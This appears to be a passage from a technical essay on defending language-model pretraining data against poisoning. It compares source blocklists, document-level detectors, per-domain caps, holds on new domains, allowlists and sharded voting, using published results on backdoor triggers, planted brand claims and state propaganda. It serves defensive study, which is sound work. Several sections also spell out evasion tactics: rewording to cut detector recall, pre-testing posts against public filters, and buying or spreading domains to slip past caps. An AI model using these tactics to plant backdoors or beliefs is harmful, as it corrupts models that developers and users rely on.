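| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the user's text after a trigger | A repeated phrase near the trigger | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting thus filters out gibberish very well, but it is much less effective against claims about companies. For 250 working gibberish documents to get through, an attacker would need about 21,000 (250 / 0.012) to reach the rewriting step. An attacker planting claims about companies would need only about 1.5 times as many documents as without rewriting.

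In the case shown in the third row, rewriting mostly broke the link between the trigger and the behavior, but the harmful answers themselves survived in 70.0% of the pages and so remained in the training data. Other triggers that Graf and colleagues tried had similar or lower survival rates.

The claims survived because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text, and this kind of poison is in the meaning. The developer could tell the model to correct false statements as it rewrites, but that would require some way to recognize them. Rewriting also takes more compute than classifying, since a language model has to generate a new version of every page. Graf and colleagues did not train models on the rewritten pages, so it is unknown how much the surviving claims would affect a model.

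### Why plausible text is the hard case

In one of the poisoned texts that Graf and colleagues used, the question is whether Citroen is better than Renault for rural driving and rough roads, and the answer is yes. An honest motorist could have written the same thing, so a filter that examines only the text must keep both versions or drop both. A filter strict enough to remove the poisoned version would also remove many genuine car reviews.

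The poster's intent makes a document poison, and any evidence of that intent lies in who posted the text, how often, and whether the accounts or websites are connected. Language models will probably get better at recognizing false claims and clumsy propaganda, but they can't recover information that a document doesn't contain.

Sometimes poisoned text does not even express the opinion it is meant to plant. Research on fine-tuning since 2025 has found that a model can acquire a trait from text written by another model, even when the text has no visible connection to that trait. The covert attack that Draganov and colleagues studied exploits a similar effect. Researchers who might spot a thousand posts praising Citroen would not find the planted opinion by reading this kind of text.

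A small number of poisoned documents can influence a model only if they push it in the same direction. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a detector for image-text pairs rather than web pages. The detector compares each pair with others in the collection. For example, it checks whether pairs with similar images have unusually different captions, and whether the same phrase recurs with unrelated images. It ranks the pairs by six such measures and looks for those near the top of several rankings.

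Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. Among the other filters, the one with the highest recall removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. TraceGuard had no information about which attack was used or how much of the collection was poisoned. These results are the best evidence here that a detector can find poison when the individual examples look plausible.

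But high recall did not always stop the attack. In one case TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison, yet the attack's success rate after training rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. When the researchers removed all the poison, the rate fell to 1.6%. Attackers who know how the detector works can also lower its recall by varying their wording. For one attack, two alternative phrasings reduced recall from 100% to 12.7%.

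Pretraining would be a much harder test for TraceGuard. Its developers measured its running time on collections of up to about 600,000 examples, while a web crawl has billions of pages. When they varied the amount of poison in one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at every level they tried below 5% of the data. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments never made up more than 0.0035% of the training data. When there was no poison to find, TraceGuard still removed 5% to 10% of collections drawn from a single source and 20% of a collection that mixed several sources.

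## Source exclusion and document-level detection compared

Blocklists miss poison on good sites, while document-level detectors miss poison that reads like ordinary text, so which protects a model better depends largely on where the poison is. The argument for source exclusion depends on most poison coming from sources a list can name. For propaganda, evidence from several teams puts that share anywhere from about an eighth to all of it.

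### How much propaganda a list can reach

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers searched. Li and colleagues had a language model suggest web addresses for state media outlets and checked each one by hand. They ended up with 1,183 addresses belonging to 640 media companies, and extracted every matching page from the FineWeb datasets. DFRLab also searched by domain name when it found about 40,000 English pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl. Both searches therefore found only pages from sources that can be put on an exclusion list, and would have missed a state media article copied onto a personal blog.

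Waight and colleagues instead searched for documents whose wording matched state-coordinated media. Only about 12% of the matching Chinese documents came from known government or news domains. In UC San Diego's press release about the study, *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, co-author Brandon Stewart attributes this to "recirculation", in which the same phrases spread through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages.

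A developer can't use a blocklist without knowing where each document came from. The study's companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains that two of the five collections in the CulturaX dataset lack reliable URLs. The page's figures for individual domains therefore cover only 141.1 million of the 189.5 million Chinese documents. Anyone filtering these documents by source would have to keep or drop the remaining quarter without checking it, whereas a document-level detector could check it because it needs only the text.

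State media content can also enter training data through commercial services. DFRLab checked archived pages from the websites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under new names, and found no article text. Many of these sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. Press releases, however, are usually plain HTML. Llama 3.1 405B reproduced almost word for word a release in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoted a documentary about the Iraq War. DFRLab credits its copy of the release to PR Newswire, which also distributes announcements for ordinary companies. A developer could block Glassbridge's own domains without losing much useful text, but blocking PR Newswire would remove a great deal of harmless business news.

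### SWARM: both defenses on the same documents

In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested a blocklist and several language models on the same web pages. They chose 20 narratives that recur in Russian state media, such as the claim that Western sanctions mainly hurt Europe. For each narrative they wrote one search query in a propagandist's terms and one in neutral terms, and native speakers translated the queries into nine languages. On January 29 and 30, 2024, automated browsers in six regions sent the queries to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo. The researchers sampled 300 results per language and could extract and label 2,183 documents.

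Two people read an English translation of each document and decided whether it supported the narrative behind its query. A third person settled disagreements. A document that merely discussed the narrative, or presented both sides, did not count as support. By this standard 388 documents (18%) supported a narrative and 1,795 did not.

The blocklist combined four public collections of propaganda and disinformation sites and flagged any document whose registered domain was on it. The language models received a yes-or-no question about the narrative and up to 12,000 characters of the document. SetFit is a small classifier that the researchers trained on their own labels. The last column below, derived from the other two, is the share of the 1,795 unsupportive documents that each method wrongly flagged.

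| Method | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 35% | 43% | 10.1% |
| SetFit | 44% | 61% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 52% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77% | 57% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 76% | 65% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 73% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.4 caught about twice as much as the blocklist, with about half as many false positives. The smaller language models caught slightly more than GPT-5.4, but they often misclassified documents that discussed a narrative as endorsing it.

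The blocklist missed 251 of the 388 supporting documents. Of these, 173 (69%) were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organizations or fact-checkers, which no developer would want to exclude. One was a commentary in the German daily taz, which argued that sanctions were failing to hurt Russia and were harming Europe. The other 78 were on fringe or unlisted sites that a more thorough list might include. Together with the 137 documents the blocklist caught, even an ideal list could have caught only 215, or about 55% of the supporting documents.

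This ceiling varies a lot by language. The same calculation gives about 84% for Russian, where the actual blocklist had a recall of 69%, and about 31% for German, where it caught two of 54 documents. A developer can expect a list of propaganda sites to work much better for filtering Russian text than German text.

The 55% figure may be too low for deliberately planted material, because the labels record what a document supports, not who was behind it. The 20 narratives include the claims that the United States seeks global dominance and that European foreign policy has double standards. Many people with no connection to Russia believe these claims and write about them in respectable newspapers. Their articles don't count as misses if the developer wants to keep out a government's campaign, but they matter as much as the government's own if the developer wants to keep the model from adopting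 the claims.

The labels are also uncertain. Agreement between coders was moderate overall, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 0.41 for English. The coders disagreed on 25% of the documents that dealt with whether the Russian economy can prosper despite sanctions, but on only 5% of those that dealt with whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology. Some of the errors in the table are therefore probably matters of opinion, and no method could have scored close to 100%.

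Search results also differ from a crawl because search engines tend to favor established sites, which would make propaganda look less concentrated on obscure ones. The researchers initially couldn't retrieve pages from several Russian state outlets, including RT and TASS. They later recovered most of them, but the final set may still slightly underrepresent such outlets. They also ran their searches about ten months before Common Crawl began saving pages from the Pravda network's English site much faster. The share of pro-Kremlin text on nameable sites could well be higher in a recent crawl than in SWARM.

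The blocklist may still be a useful filter with a precision of 43%. Excluding a source is worthwhile if b > v / (v + h), so a developer should drop sites whose pages are 43% bad if a bad page does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a good page does good. However, the researchers found these pages by searching for propaganda topics, so the share of bad pages across the whole sites is probably lower.

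### When bad documents are rare

In SWARM almost one document in five was bad, while poison is likely to make up a tiny part of a crawl. This makes a large difference to how many of a detector's alarms are correct. If b is the share of bad documents, d the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate, then

precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

GPT-5.4's results imply a false-positive rate of about 5.5%. It caught 69% of the 388 documents that supported a narrative, or about 268. Its precision was 73%, so it must have flagged about 367 documents in all. About 99 of those were false alarms, out of the 1,795 documents that did not support a narrative.

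At the same rates, in a corpus of 10 million documents where one in 10,000 is bad, the detector would catch 690 of the 1,000 bad documents and wrongly flag about 550,000 good ones. Only about one flagged document in 800 would be bad. There would be too many flagged documents to review by hand, and a developer who deleted them all would lose 5.5% of the corpus and still have 310 bad documents in it, more than a simple backdoor needs. For half of the flagged documents to be bad, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.007%, or 800 times lower.

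The 5.5% is only illustrative, because the good documents in SWARM were unusually hard to classify. All of them came up in searches about subjects such as sanctions, the war or gay rights in Russia. A detector is unlikely to flag a page about pruning apple trees, so its false-positive rate on a web crawl should be much lower, though Tonneau and colleagues did not measure it.

Two blocklists give a rough idea of the difference, though they name different sites. The one in SWARM flagged 15% of the documents, whereas the list of state outlets that Li and colleagues used matches only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages in a crawl. Even if GPT-5.4's false alarms also became about 40 times rarer, it would still wrongly flag about 14,000 documents in the example, and only about one alarm in 20 would be correct.

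The test was too easy in another respect, because the researchers told GPT-5.4 which narrative to look for in each document. A developer would have to ask about all 20 narratives, as well as any that the researchers hadn't thought of, and each extra question could produce another false alarm.

A large corpus can lose a few percent of its text without much harm, so the damage from false alarms depends more on which pages are removed. These are mainly honest pages about the same subjects as the propaganda, and some of them are becoming scarcer in crawls. Among the English state media pages that Li and colleagues found, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the sharp rise since late 2024 to publishers opting out of crawling, which reduced the pages from independent broadcasters several-fold and those from controlled outlets far less.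 A detector that wrongly removed the remaining independent reports on the war would leave even less training text to balance the official version.

A blocklist also becomes less precise when poison is rare, but its mistakes are easier to find. A person can inspect the entries that remove the most pages, as RefinedWeb's developers did. Half a million separate alarms from a document-level detector can't be checked this way unless the developer groups them, for instance by website, which means using source information again.

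### An exclusion list at search time

Removing documents is useful only if it changes the claims in a model's output. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a small test of this with an AI system that searches the web. Researchers can apply a source exclusion list to such a system without training a new model.

The test used "data voids", topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. For example, the researchers asked whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which they say had not happened. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers to questions about contested or false claims, and both repeated the claim in about 70% of them. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude did so in 28%.

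The researchers then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 matched pairs of answers. At least one of the sites turned up in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the list did not demonstrably change how often Claude agreed with the claim, which it did in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other.

With so few answers, a real change of 20 percentage points in either direction could easily go unnoticed, so this result is not good evidence that the list was useless. Still, it fits with what the Global Disinformation Index observed. Mistral never appeared to read the main Russian state outlets (TASS, RT and Sputnik), but it presented their claims as true more often than Claude, which did read them. The claims may have reached Mistral through other websites. The organization recommends exclusion lists as a partial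 solution, so it had no obvious motive to play down their effect.

Exclusion might be more effective in pretraining than in search. A search tool that cannot use one site will look for another that answers the same question, while a model that never trained on any text about Volnoye has no false report to repeat. But this advantage disappears if copies of the report are on sites that the exclusion list doesn't name.

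### How many documents survive both defenses

A developer can use a blocklist first and then run a detector on what is left. If the two make their mistakes independently, the expected number of poisoned documents that survive both is

S = N(1 − cr)(1 − d).

N is the number of poisoned documents the attacker places, and c is the share of them on sources that a list could name. The list's recall on those sources is r (called p in the formula for source exclusion alone), and the detector's recall is d.

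In this example, an attacker places 2,000 documents, the list covers 90% of those on listable sources, and the detector catches half of what it examines. If c is 0.9, the list removes 1,620 documents and the detector reduces the remaining 380 to 190. If c is 0.1, the list removes only 180 and the detector reduces the remaining 1,820 to 910. A total of 190 is below the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor, though above the 100 that failed, and 910 is far above both. The next table shows what happens if the developer improves either defense.

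| Defenses | Survivors if c = 0.9 | Survivors if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector only (d = 0.5) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| List (r = 0.9) and detector (d = 0.5) | 190 | 910 |
| Perfect list (r = 1) and the same detector | 100 | 900 |
| The original list and a better detector (d = 0.9) | 38 | 182 |

Further improving the exclusion list is worthwhile when most of the poison is on a few bad sites, because the list can remove much of it. When the poison is scattered, perfecting the list removes only ten more documents, so the developer should work on the detector instead.

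The formula is accurate only if the list and the detector are independent, meaning that the detector catches the same share of the documents the list missed as of those it removed. This assumption fails if the developer trained the detector on articles from known propaganda sites. The detector may then recognize the style of those sites and miss the same claims in a newspaper column. Suppose it catches 56% of the documents on listed sites and only 25% of the others. Its overall recall is still about 50% when c is 0.9, but 285 documents survive instead of 190.

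The errors can also be related in a way that helps the developer. The listed sites might publish polished articles that the detector misses, while the poison elsewhere is crude comment spam that it usually catches. If the detector caught 75% of the poisoned documents that the list missed, only 95 would remain.

SWARM can't show which of these is more realistic, because Tonneau and colleagues don't report how the blocklist and GPT-5.4 perform together. The blocklist missed 251 supporting documents and GPT-5.4 missed about 120. If their errors were independent, about 78 documents would get past both. The published totals allow any number from zero (if the blocklist caught everything GPT-5.4 missed) to about 120 (if it caught none of it).

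When Graf and colleagues estimated how many poisoned comments reach a training set, they measured each step's survival rate only on pages that had passed the earlier steps. These conditional rates can be multiplied without assuming that the filters reject pages independently. A developer can do the same by testing the detector on documents that have already passed the blocklist.

Bergmanis and colleagues did something similar, though less formally. Their blocklists for TildeOpen included the Pravda network but still missed some propaganda, so they added a topic filter to catch it.

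The expected number of surviving documents can also hide a large risk. Suppose an attacker puts 1,800 of the 2,000 documents on one domain, which has a 90% chance of being on the exclusion list. With a detector that catches half, 100 documents survive if the domain is listed and 1,000 if it isn't. The average is again 190, but there is a 10% chance that 1,000 survive. Copies of one template create a similar risk, because a detector that misses one copy will probably miss them all.

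Attackers can also post only documents they know will pass detection. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run publicly released filters on a text before posting it. An attacker who writes ten versions of a comment and posts only those that pass a public detector reduces d to almost zero against a developer who uses the same detector. Keeping the detector private makes this harder.

### Four kinds of attackers

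Source exclusion works best against an attacker who runs their own network of sites. All the English pages DFRLab counted from the Pravda network share one domain, so a single blocklist entry removes them. The articles are much harder for a document-level detector to catch, since each one may resemble ordinary news. The blocklist will miss copies on other people's sites, and it protects a model only if someone finds the network before the developer finalizes the training data.

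For scattered comments, by contrast, detection is the only practical choice of the two. Graf and colleagues estimated that an attacker has a 0.13% chance of success per page. An attacker who tried every crawled page would therefore affect about 0.13% of documents, almost twice the share that Wikipedia contributes to the Dolma 3 dataset (0.067%).

There is less evidence about attackers who break into a reputable site, so this comparison is based on reasoning rather than measurement. If an attacker adds a few pages to a newspaper's website, excluding the whole newspaper would remove far more legitimate text than poisoned text. Once the break-in is discovered, the developer can exclude the affected URL paths for the relevant dates. A detector might catch the pages earlier if they look out of place, but not if they imitate the newspaper's own reporting.

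A dated exclusion entry can deal with a domain that has been bought, once the developer knows when it changed hands. A document-level detector doesn't use the domain's history, so the previous owner's good reputation can't skew its results, but it also can't use the change of owner as a warning sign.

The second column of the table shows c, the share of poison on sources that a list could reasonably name.

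| Attacker | c | Source exclusion | Document-level detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own network of sites | Near 1 | Strong once somebody finds the domains; misses copies elsewhere | Catches gibberish and some repeated templates; misses articles that resemble ordinary news |
| Scattered comments | Near 0 | Almost useless without blocking many good sites | The only practical option of the two; catches gibberish but misses plausible opinions |
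| Compromised reputable site | Near 0 until discovery | Weak at first; entries for paths and dates work afterwards | Catches text that looks out of place; misses good imitations of the site |
| Bought domain | Near 1 after the change of owner | Strong with the right start date; an undated allowlist helps the attacker | Works as it does for an own network; ignores the old reputation |

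## Using reputation for limits, delays and closer checks

A developer may have reason to suspect a website but not enough reason to exclude it. For example, a three-week-old site about car maintenance may be honest, or somebody may have built it to plant opinions about Citroen, and it has no track record to show which. Instead of excluding the site, the developer can wait before using its pages, limit how many it uses, or check them more strictly. An allowlist is normally harsher than an exclusion list because it excludes every site not on it, but a developer can also use one to exempt sites from these measures.

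| Measure | What the developer does | Attacker it mainly hinders | Cost to honest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Sets aside pages from new domains, then checks the domains again | Owner of short-lived sites | New sites enter the training data months late |
| Cap | Admits a fixed number of documents per source | Owner of a few large sites | Large sites lose most of their pages |
| Lower weight | Trains on a random fraction of a source's documents | Anyone who can't easily publish more | Doubtful sites lose the same fraction |
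| Stricter check | Uses a stricter detector on doubtful sources | Author of crude or repetitive poison | Doubtful sites lose more pages by mistake |
| Allowlist | Admits only listed sources | Owner of an unlisted site | Unlisted sites lose everything |

### Holding back new domains

Many mail servers give unknown senders worse service until they have a record, a practice called greylisting. *Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012) describes the usual method. The server answers an unfamiliar sender with a temporary error. An ordinary mail server tries again later and gets through, while much spam software moves on to the next address. The delay also gives blocklists time to add a spammer before the next attempt. Greylisting delays mail from honest senders too. Some of their servers wait an hour or more before trying again, and a few never do. A company that moves its mail server to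 a new internet address becomes unknown again.

Spamhaus similarly keeps a Zero Reputation Domain list, which automatically includes newly registered and previously dormant domains for 24 hours, then removes them, or moves them to another list if they turn out to be malicious. According to Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* (2026), honest owners rarely use a domain on its first day, while criminals use up hundreds of new ones daily.

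A 24-hour hold would do little for pretraining, because a poisoner already needs a site that stays up until a crawler finds it. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's crawl took two weeks. Many throwaway domains don't last that long. *DarkDNS* (2024) cites a 2018 finding that most newly observed domains become inactive after four hours.

A useful hold would therefore last months. The crawler saves pages as usual, and the developer sets aside those from new domains for, say, six months. If a domain isn't on any blocklist by then, its saved pages go into the training data. The domain's owner can't remove poison from the saved copies. But the hold catches poison only if somebody looks for it during those six months.

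Most delayed sites would not be known to be bad. For April to September 2026, Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Updates* (2026) gives 57.1 million new domains and 3.37 million malicious or suspicious listings. Even if every listing were for a new domain, about 94% of new domains would be unlisted. Their owners would lose little from the delay, but the training data would lack recent material. A site that doctors set up during an epidemic may be most useful in its first six months.

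### Caps and the price of 50 domains

A cap limits how much any one source can contribute, even if nobody suspects that source. If a developer admits at most five documents per registered domain, an attacker who wants to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set needs 50 domains. At an assumed price of $10 each, the domains cost $500.

This is a low price for the attacker and a very high one for the developer. The August crawl contained 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, or about 65 pages per domain. A cap of five could keep at most 166 million pages, and the true number would be lower because many domains have fewer than five. The same calculation for other caps gives:

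| Cap per domain | Domains needed for 250 documents | Cost at $10 each | Most pages the cap could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | $2,500 | 33 million (1.5%) |
| 5 | 50 | $500 | 166 million (7.7%) |
| 20 | 13 | $130 | 662 million (31%) |
| 50 | 5 | $50 | 1.66 billion (77%) |

A tight cap also changes the mix of the remaining text. Under a five-page cap, a newspaper with a million pages contributes no more pages than a spam blog with five. Capping only sources without an established record makes more sense, because the newspaper keeps all its pages and the attacker must still spend $500 on 50 new domains.

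The cap has to apply to each registered domain rather than each host, because anyone who owns a domain can create as many hosts under it as they like for free. All the blogs on a hosting platform may then have to share one cap. The cap also has to apply to the whole corpus rather than to each snapshot. Five documents per snapshot would allow 520 from a single domain across the 104 snapshots that Olmo 3 started from. An attacker can also put several poisoned texts on one long page, so the developer should limit tokens as well as documents.

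Now suppose the developer also rejects any page that the crawler saved before its domain was a year old. The attacker has to renew the 50 domains for a second year, which brings the cost to $1,000. The attacker also has to wait more than a year, instead of only until a crawler finds the sites. A state propaganda agency would hardly notice the extra $500, but the delay gives investigators time to find the sites and makes the attack useless for influencing opinion about current events. The attacker could skip the wait by buying old domains, so the developer should count a domain's age from its last change of owner.

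Neither rule stops poisoning through comments on established sites. An attacker who posts one comment on each of 250 old blogs poisons only one page per blog, well under the cap, and all the blogs pass the age test. If the developer keeps five random pages from a blog with 1,000, the poisoned page will probably be dropped, but only because nearly all the clean pages are dropped too. The attacker can avoid this by choosing blogs with only a few pages.

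Linking related domains would hinder an attacker with 50 domains more than a higher price would, because all 50 would share one cap. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, proposed a similar policy for domain abuse in January 2026. It would require a registrar that finds one malicious domain to check others associated with it. Spamhaus supports the policy but expects disputes over what counts as associated. Two domains might share an owner, an account, a credit card or a server. An AI developer can't see which credit card paid for a domain, and thousands of unrelated honest sites may share a server.

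### Lower weights and stricter checks

With a weight of 0.1, the developer trains on a random tenth of a source's documents. If an attacker has 1,000 poisoned documents on doubtful sites, about 100 of them enter the training data. But an attacker who owns the sites can publish 10,000 documents with almost no extra effort, and about 1,000 of those will enter. A cap works better against this attacker, because adding pages to a site doesn't raise its limit. A lower weight is more useful where each extra document takes some effort, as with comments on other people's blogs.

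Weights and caps make sense because a model usually learns more from a site's first pages than from later ones, and because a simple backdoor may fail if only a hundred poisoned documents get through. If all good pages were equally valuable and all poisoned pages equally harmful, the best choice under the threshold v / (v + h) would always be to keep all of a source or none of it.

A detector can also treat pages from sources with a doubtful reputation more strictly. Kucherawy and Crocker suggest something similar for email, where a cautious administrator could greylist senders on a blocklist instead of rejecting their mail. The ending of a domain name is one signal that is easy to check. Spamhaus listed 17.5% of all .cfd domains between October 2025 and March 2026, compared with 0.3% of .com domains. Excluding every .cfd site would be unfair to the 82.5% that were not listed, but checking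 their pages more closely would do them little harm.

Automated ratings of news sites are also too inaccurate for exclusion, but they may be accurate enough for deciding which sites to limit, delay or check more closely. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sorts news domains into reliable, questionable and unreliable. It uses the text of the articles and a map of which domains people shared in the same Telegram chats, since unreliable sites tend to appear together. The best version was right 63% of the time, compared with 55% for a program that used the text alone and 36% for random guessing. It recognized 101 of 171 unreliable domains. The method doesn't help with sites that exist only for crawlers, because nobody shares them.

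To see what a developer gains and loses by checking only doubtful sources, suppose a corpus has 10 million documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, and doubtful sources supply 5% of all documents and 60% of the poisoned ones. Suppose also that the detector is as accurate as GPT-5.4 was in the SWARM test.

| Documents checked | Poison caught | Good documents wrongly flagged | Poison left |
|---|---|---|---|
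| All 10 million | 690 | about 550,000 | 310 |
| The 500,000 from doubtful sources | 414 | about 27,000 | 586 |

False alarms fall by a factor of 20, but much more poison gets through, because a poisoned document now escapes if either the reputation or the detector misses it. In the survivor formula N(1 − cr)(1 − d), it has to get past both defenses. The developer should therefore still run a more lenient detector on everything else, much as TildeOpen's developers ran a topic filter on the Russian text that their lists had let through.

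### Allowlists

An allowlist stops an attacker whose only sites are new and unlisted, but not one who comments on a listed blog, makes a well-timed Wikipedia edit, or buys a listed domain after its registration lapses.

Greylisting systems automatically build a kind of allowlist, since a sender who retries properly can stay exempt from later delays. Kucherawy and Crocker write that the vast majority of mail comes from senders on a well-developed exception list, so only a small proportion is delayed. The web is probably less concentrated than email. An allowlist of a million domains would admit 3% of the domains in the August crawl. Those domains presumably have far more than 3% of the pages, but the list would exclude the hobbyist's site about apple trees, along with most of what people write about rare hobbies, local history and minority languages.

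Using the allowlist to exempt sites from limits is less wasteful than using it to decide which sites to include. Listed sites skip the hold, the cap and the strict detector. Unlisted sites still get in, but under those limits, so an honest site missing from the list loses some pages and waits a few months instead of being excluded entirely.

### Comments, open forms and earlier snapshots

Graf and colleagues suggest three measures for poison that other people post on a site, though they have not tested any of them.

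- **Handle comments separately.** The extraction program could delete comments or put them through their own filters.
- **Flag pages with open forms.** A developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
- **Compare snapshots.** A program could look for user-written text that has appeared on a page since an earlier crawl, and treat the page as riskier.

If comments were handled separately from articles, a good article could no longer help a bad comment pass filters that score whole pages. A program that recognized WordPress's comment sections would cover most pages with comments. Deleting all comments would also remove readers' corrections and advice, and would leave almost nothing of a forum. Filtering comments separately would keep some of this text, but a 40-word comment contains little text for a classifier to use.

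About 3.4% of pages in the crawl have comments, and 23% of those have open forms. Flags for open forms would therefore apply to only about 0.8% of the crawl, so lowering the weight of those pages would affect little text. The attacker's obvious response is to create accounts and post on the other pages with comments. That takes more work, and site owners can add to it by limiting how fast each account may post.

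Suppose a 2015 article about tire pressure has 12 comments and looks the same in every crawl until 2026, when a thirteenth comment praises Citroen. A developer who compares the snapshots can keep the older copy or check the new comment. If similar comments appeared on hundreds of old pages between the same two crawls, they would be much stronger evidence of a campaign than any one of them alone. The developer has to compare the snapshots before the pipeline discards older copies of each URL.

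A page can only be compared with an earlier copy if a crawler has saved it before. About a third of the pages in the August crawl (0.7 billion of 2.14 billion) were at addresses new to Common Crawl. Honest discussions also gain comments between crawls, so an active forum would trigger the warning every time.

### What theory says about grouping data by source

Reputation is one reason to keep track of where documents came from. Theoretical work has also shown that grouping documents by source can itself help a learner resist bad data, even if the learner knows nothing about the sources in advance.

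Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, consider the problem of estimating a set of probabilities, such as how often each word follows a certain phrase, from data that many people supply. Each source provides at least m samples. A share β of the sources is bad and can supply anything. The probabilities behind each good source's data differ from the true ones by at most η, where the difference is the sum of the absolute gaps between them. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is then of the order

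η + β / √m.

The second term reflects the benefit of grouping samples by source. With one sample per source, an attacker can shift the estimate by about β, because a false sample looks like any other. With 100 samples per source, an honest source's average is usually within about 0.1 of the true value, so a source whose average is off by much more than that stands out. To avoid detection, the attacker can move each bad source's average only slightly, which reduces the shift in the estimate to about β / 10.

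The method that achieves this error requires β to be below 1/900, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, which rules it out for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Later work such as *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) offers faster methods for distributions with a particular structure. But Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can reliably get the error below 2η + β / √(2m), even with infinitely many sources. If β is 0.001, m is 100 and honest sources differ by η = 0.1, this minimum is about 0.2, nearly all of it due to disagreement among honest sources.

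Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, study how to train a predictor instead of estimating probabilities. They assume that fewer than half the sources are bad and that all the good ones draw their data from the same distribution. Their method compares every pair of sources by asking how differently any candidate model could perform on the two. It keeps a source if it is close to at least half of the others. Since most sources are good, every source it keeps is close to at least one good one and can do only limited damage. With g good sources, the error above the best possible shrinks roughly as

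1 / √(g × m) + β / √m,

so it approaches zero as each source supplies more data. Merging all the data first destroys this advantage. They prove that an attacker can keep the error of any such learner from approaching zero, however much data it has. Most pretraining pipelines do merge their sources.

They also prove that adding sources is not enough. In the worst case, the error can exceed β / (8m) however many sources there are, so the data per source has to grow. This is a reason to avoid tight caps, since a cap of five pages per site sets m to 5. A developer can avoid this problem by judging each site on all its pages and capping only the pages used for training.

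The guarantees don't apply to the web because honest websites do not share a distribution. A recipe site differs far more from a court's website than a poisoned blog does from the same blog before the attack. A filter that kept only sources resembling half of the others would probably discard every Uyghur site before it removed any poison. The developer could compare only similar sites, but the attacker's sites may then no longer be a small share of the group. An attacker can register 41 domains for $410 and outnumber the 40 honest sites on a narrow subject, whereas reaching even 1/900 of all domains in the August crawl would take about 37,000 new ones, or $370,000.

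The theory also measures average error. A blog with one poisoned comment among 1,000 pages has almost the same statistics as it would without the comment, so the filter would keep it. The average error would hardly change even if the comment helped plant a backdoor.

### Letting many models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defense with a guarantee that holds even if honest sources have little in common. The developer divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. A poisoned example can influence only the model trained on its shard.

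Let V₁ be the number of votes for the winning answer and V₂ the number for the runner-up. An attacker who controls one model can move its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1,

no attacker can change the answer by adding, removing or altering k training examples. For instance, a vote of 300 to 100 is safe against 99 changes. The proof does not require anyone to identify the poison.

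The strength of this defense depends on how well a model can learn from a small shard. Levine and Feizi could guarantee that the answers for at least half the test images would not change when more than 500 images were added to the training data for a collection of handwritten digits, but only nine for CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, no defense can be more than a constant factor better than this one, provided that each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

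Ghitu and Wicker extended the method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026). They divided 50,000 examples of AI agents using software tools into 500 shards and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models choose a different valid action. The models picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, because all 500 models had to run. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answering about six times faster but lowered the accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

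All 500 models started as copies of the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in all of them. To protect against poisoning in pretraining, the developer would have to train every model from scratch. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires a gap of 501 votes, so it needs at least 501 models that all agree. If the developer split a corpus of 10 trillion tokens among them, each would get about 20 billion, enough for a model with one billion parameters at the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Training them would take no more computing power than training one large model on the whole corpus, but the developer would end up with 501 small models and would have to run all of them for every answer.

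Grouping documents by source would let the guarantee cover more poisoned documents. The usual method assigns each example to a shard separately, so 250 poisoned documents from one website could reach 250 models. If the developer puts all documents from a domain in the same shard, those 250 documents reach only one model. An attacker with 50 domains can then influence at most 50 models, so a gap of 101 votes is enough to guarantee the result, however many documents each domain contains. An attacker who posts comments on 250 different blogs could still reach 250 models.
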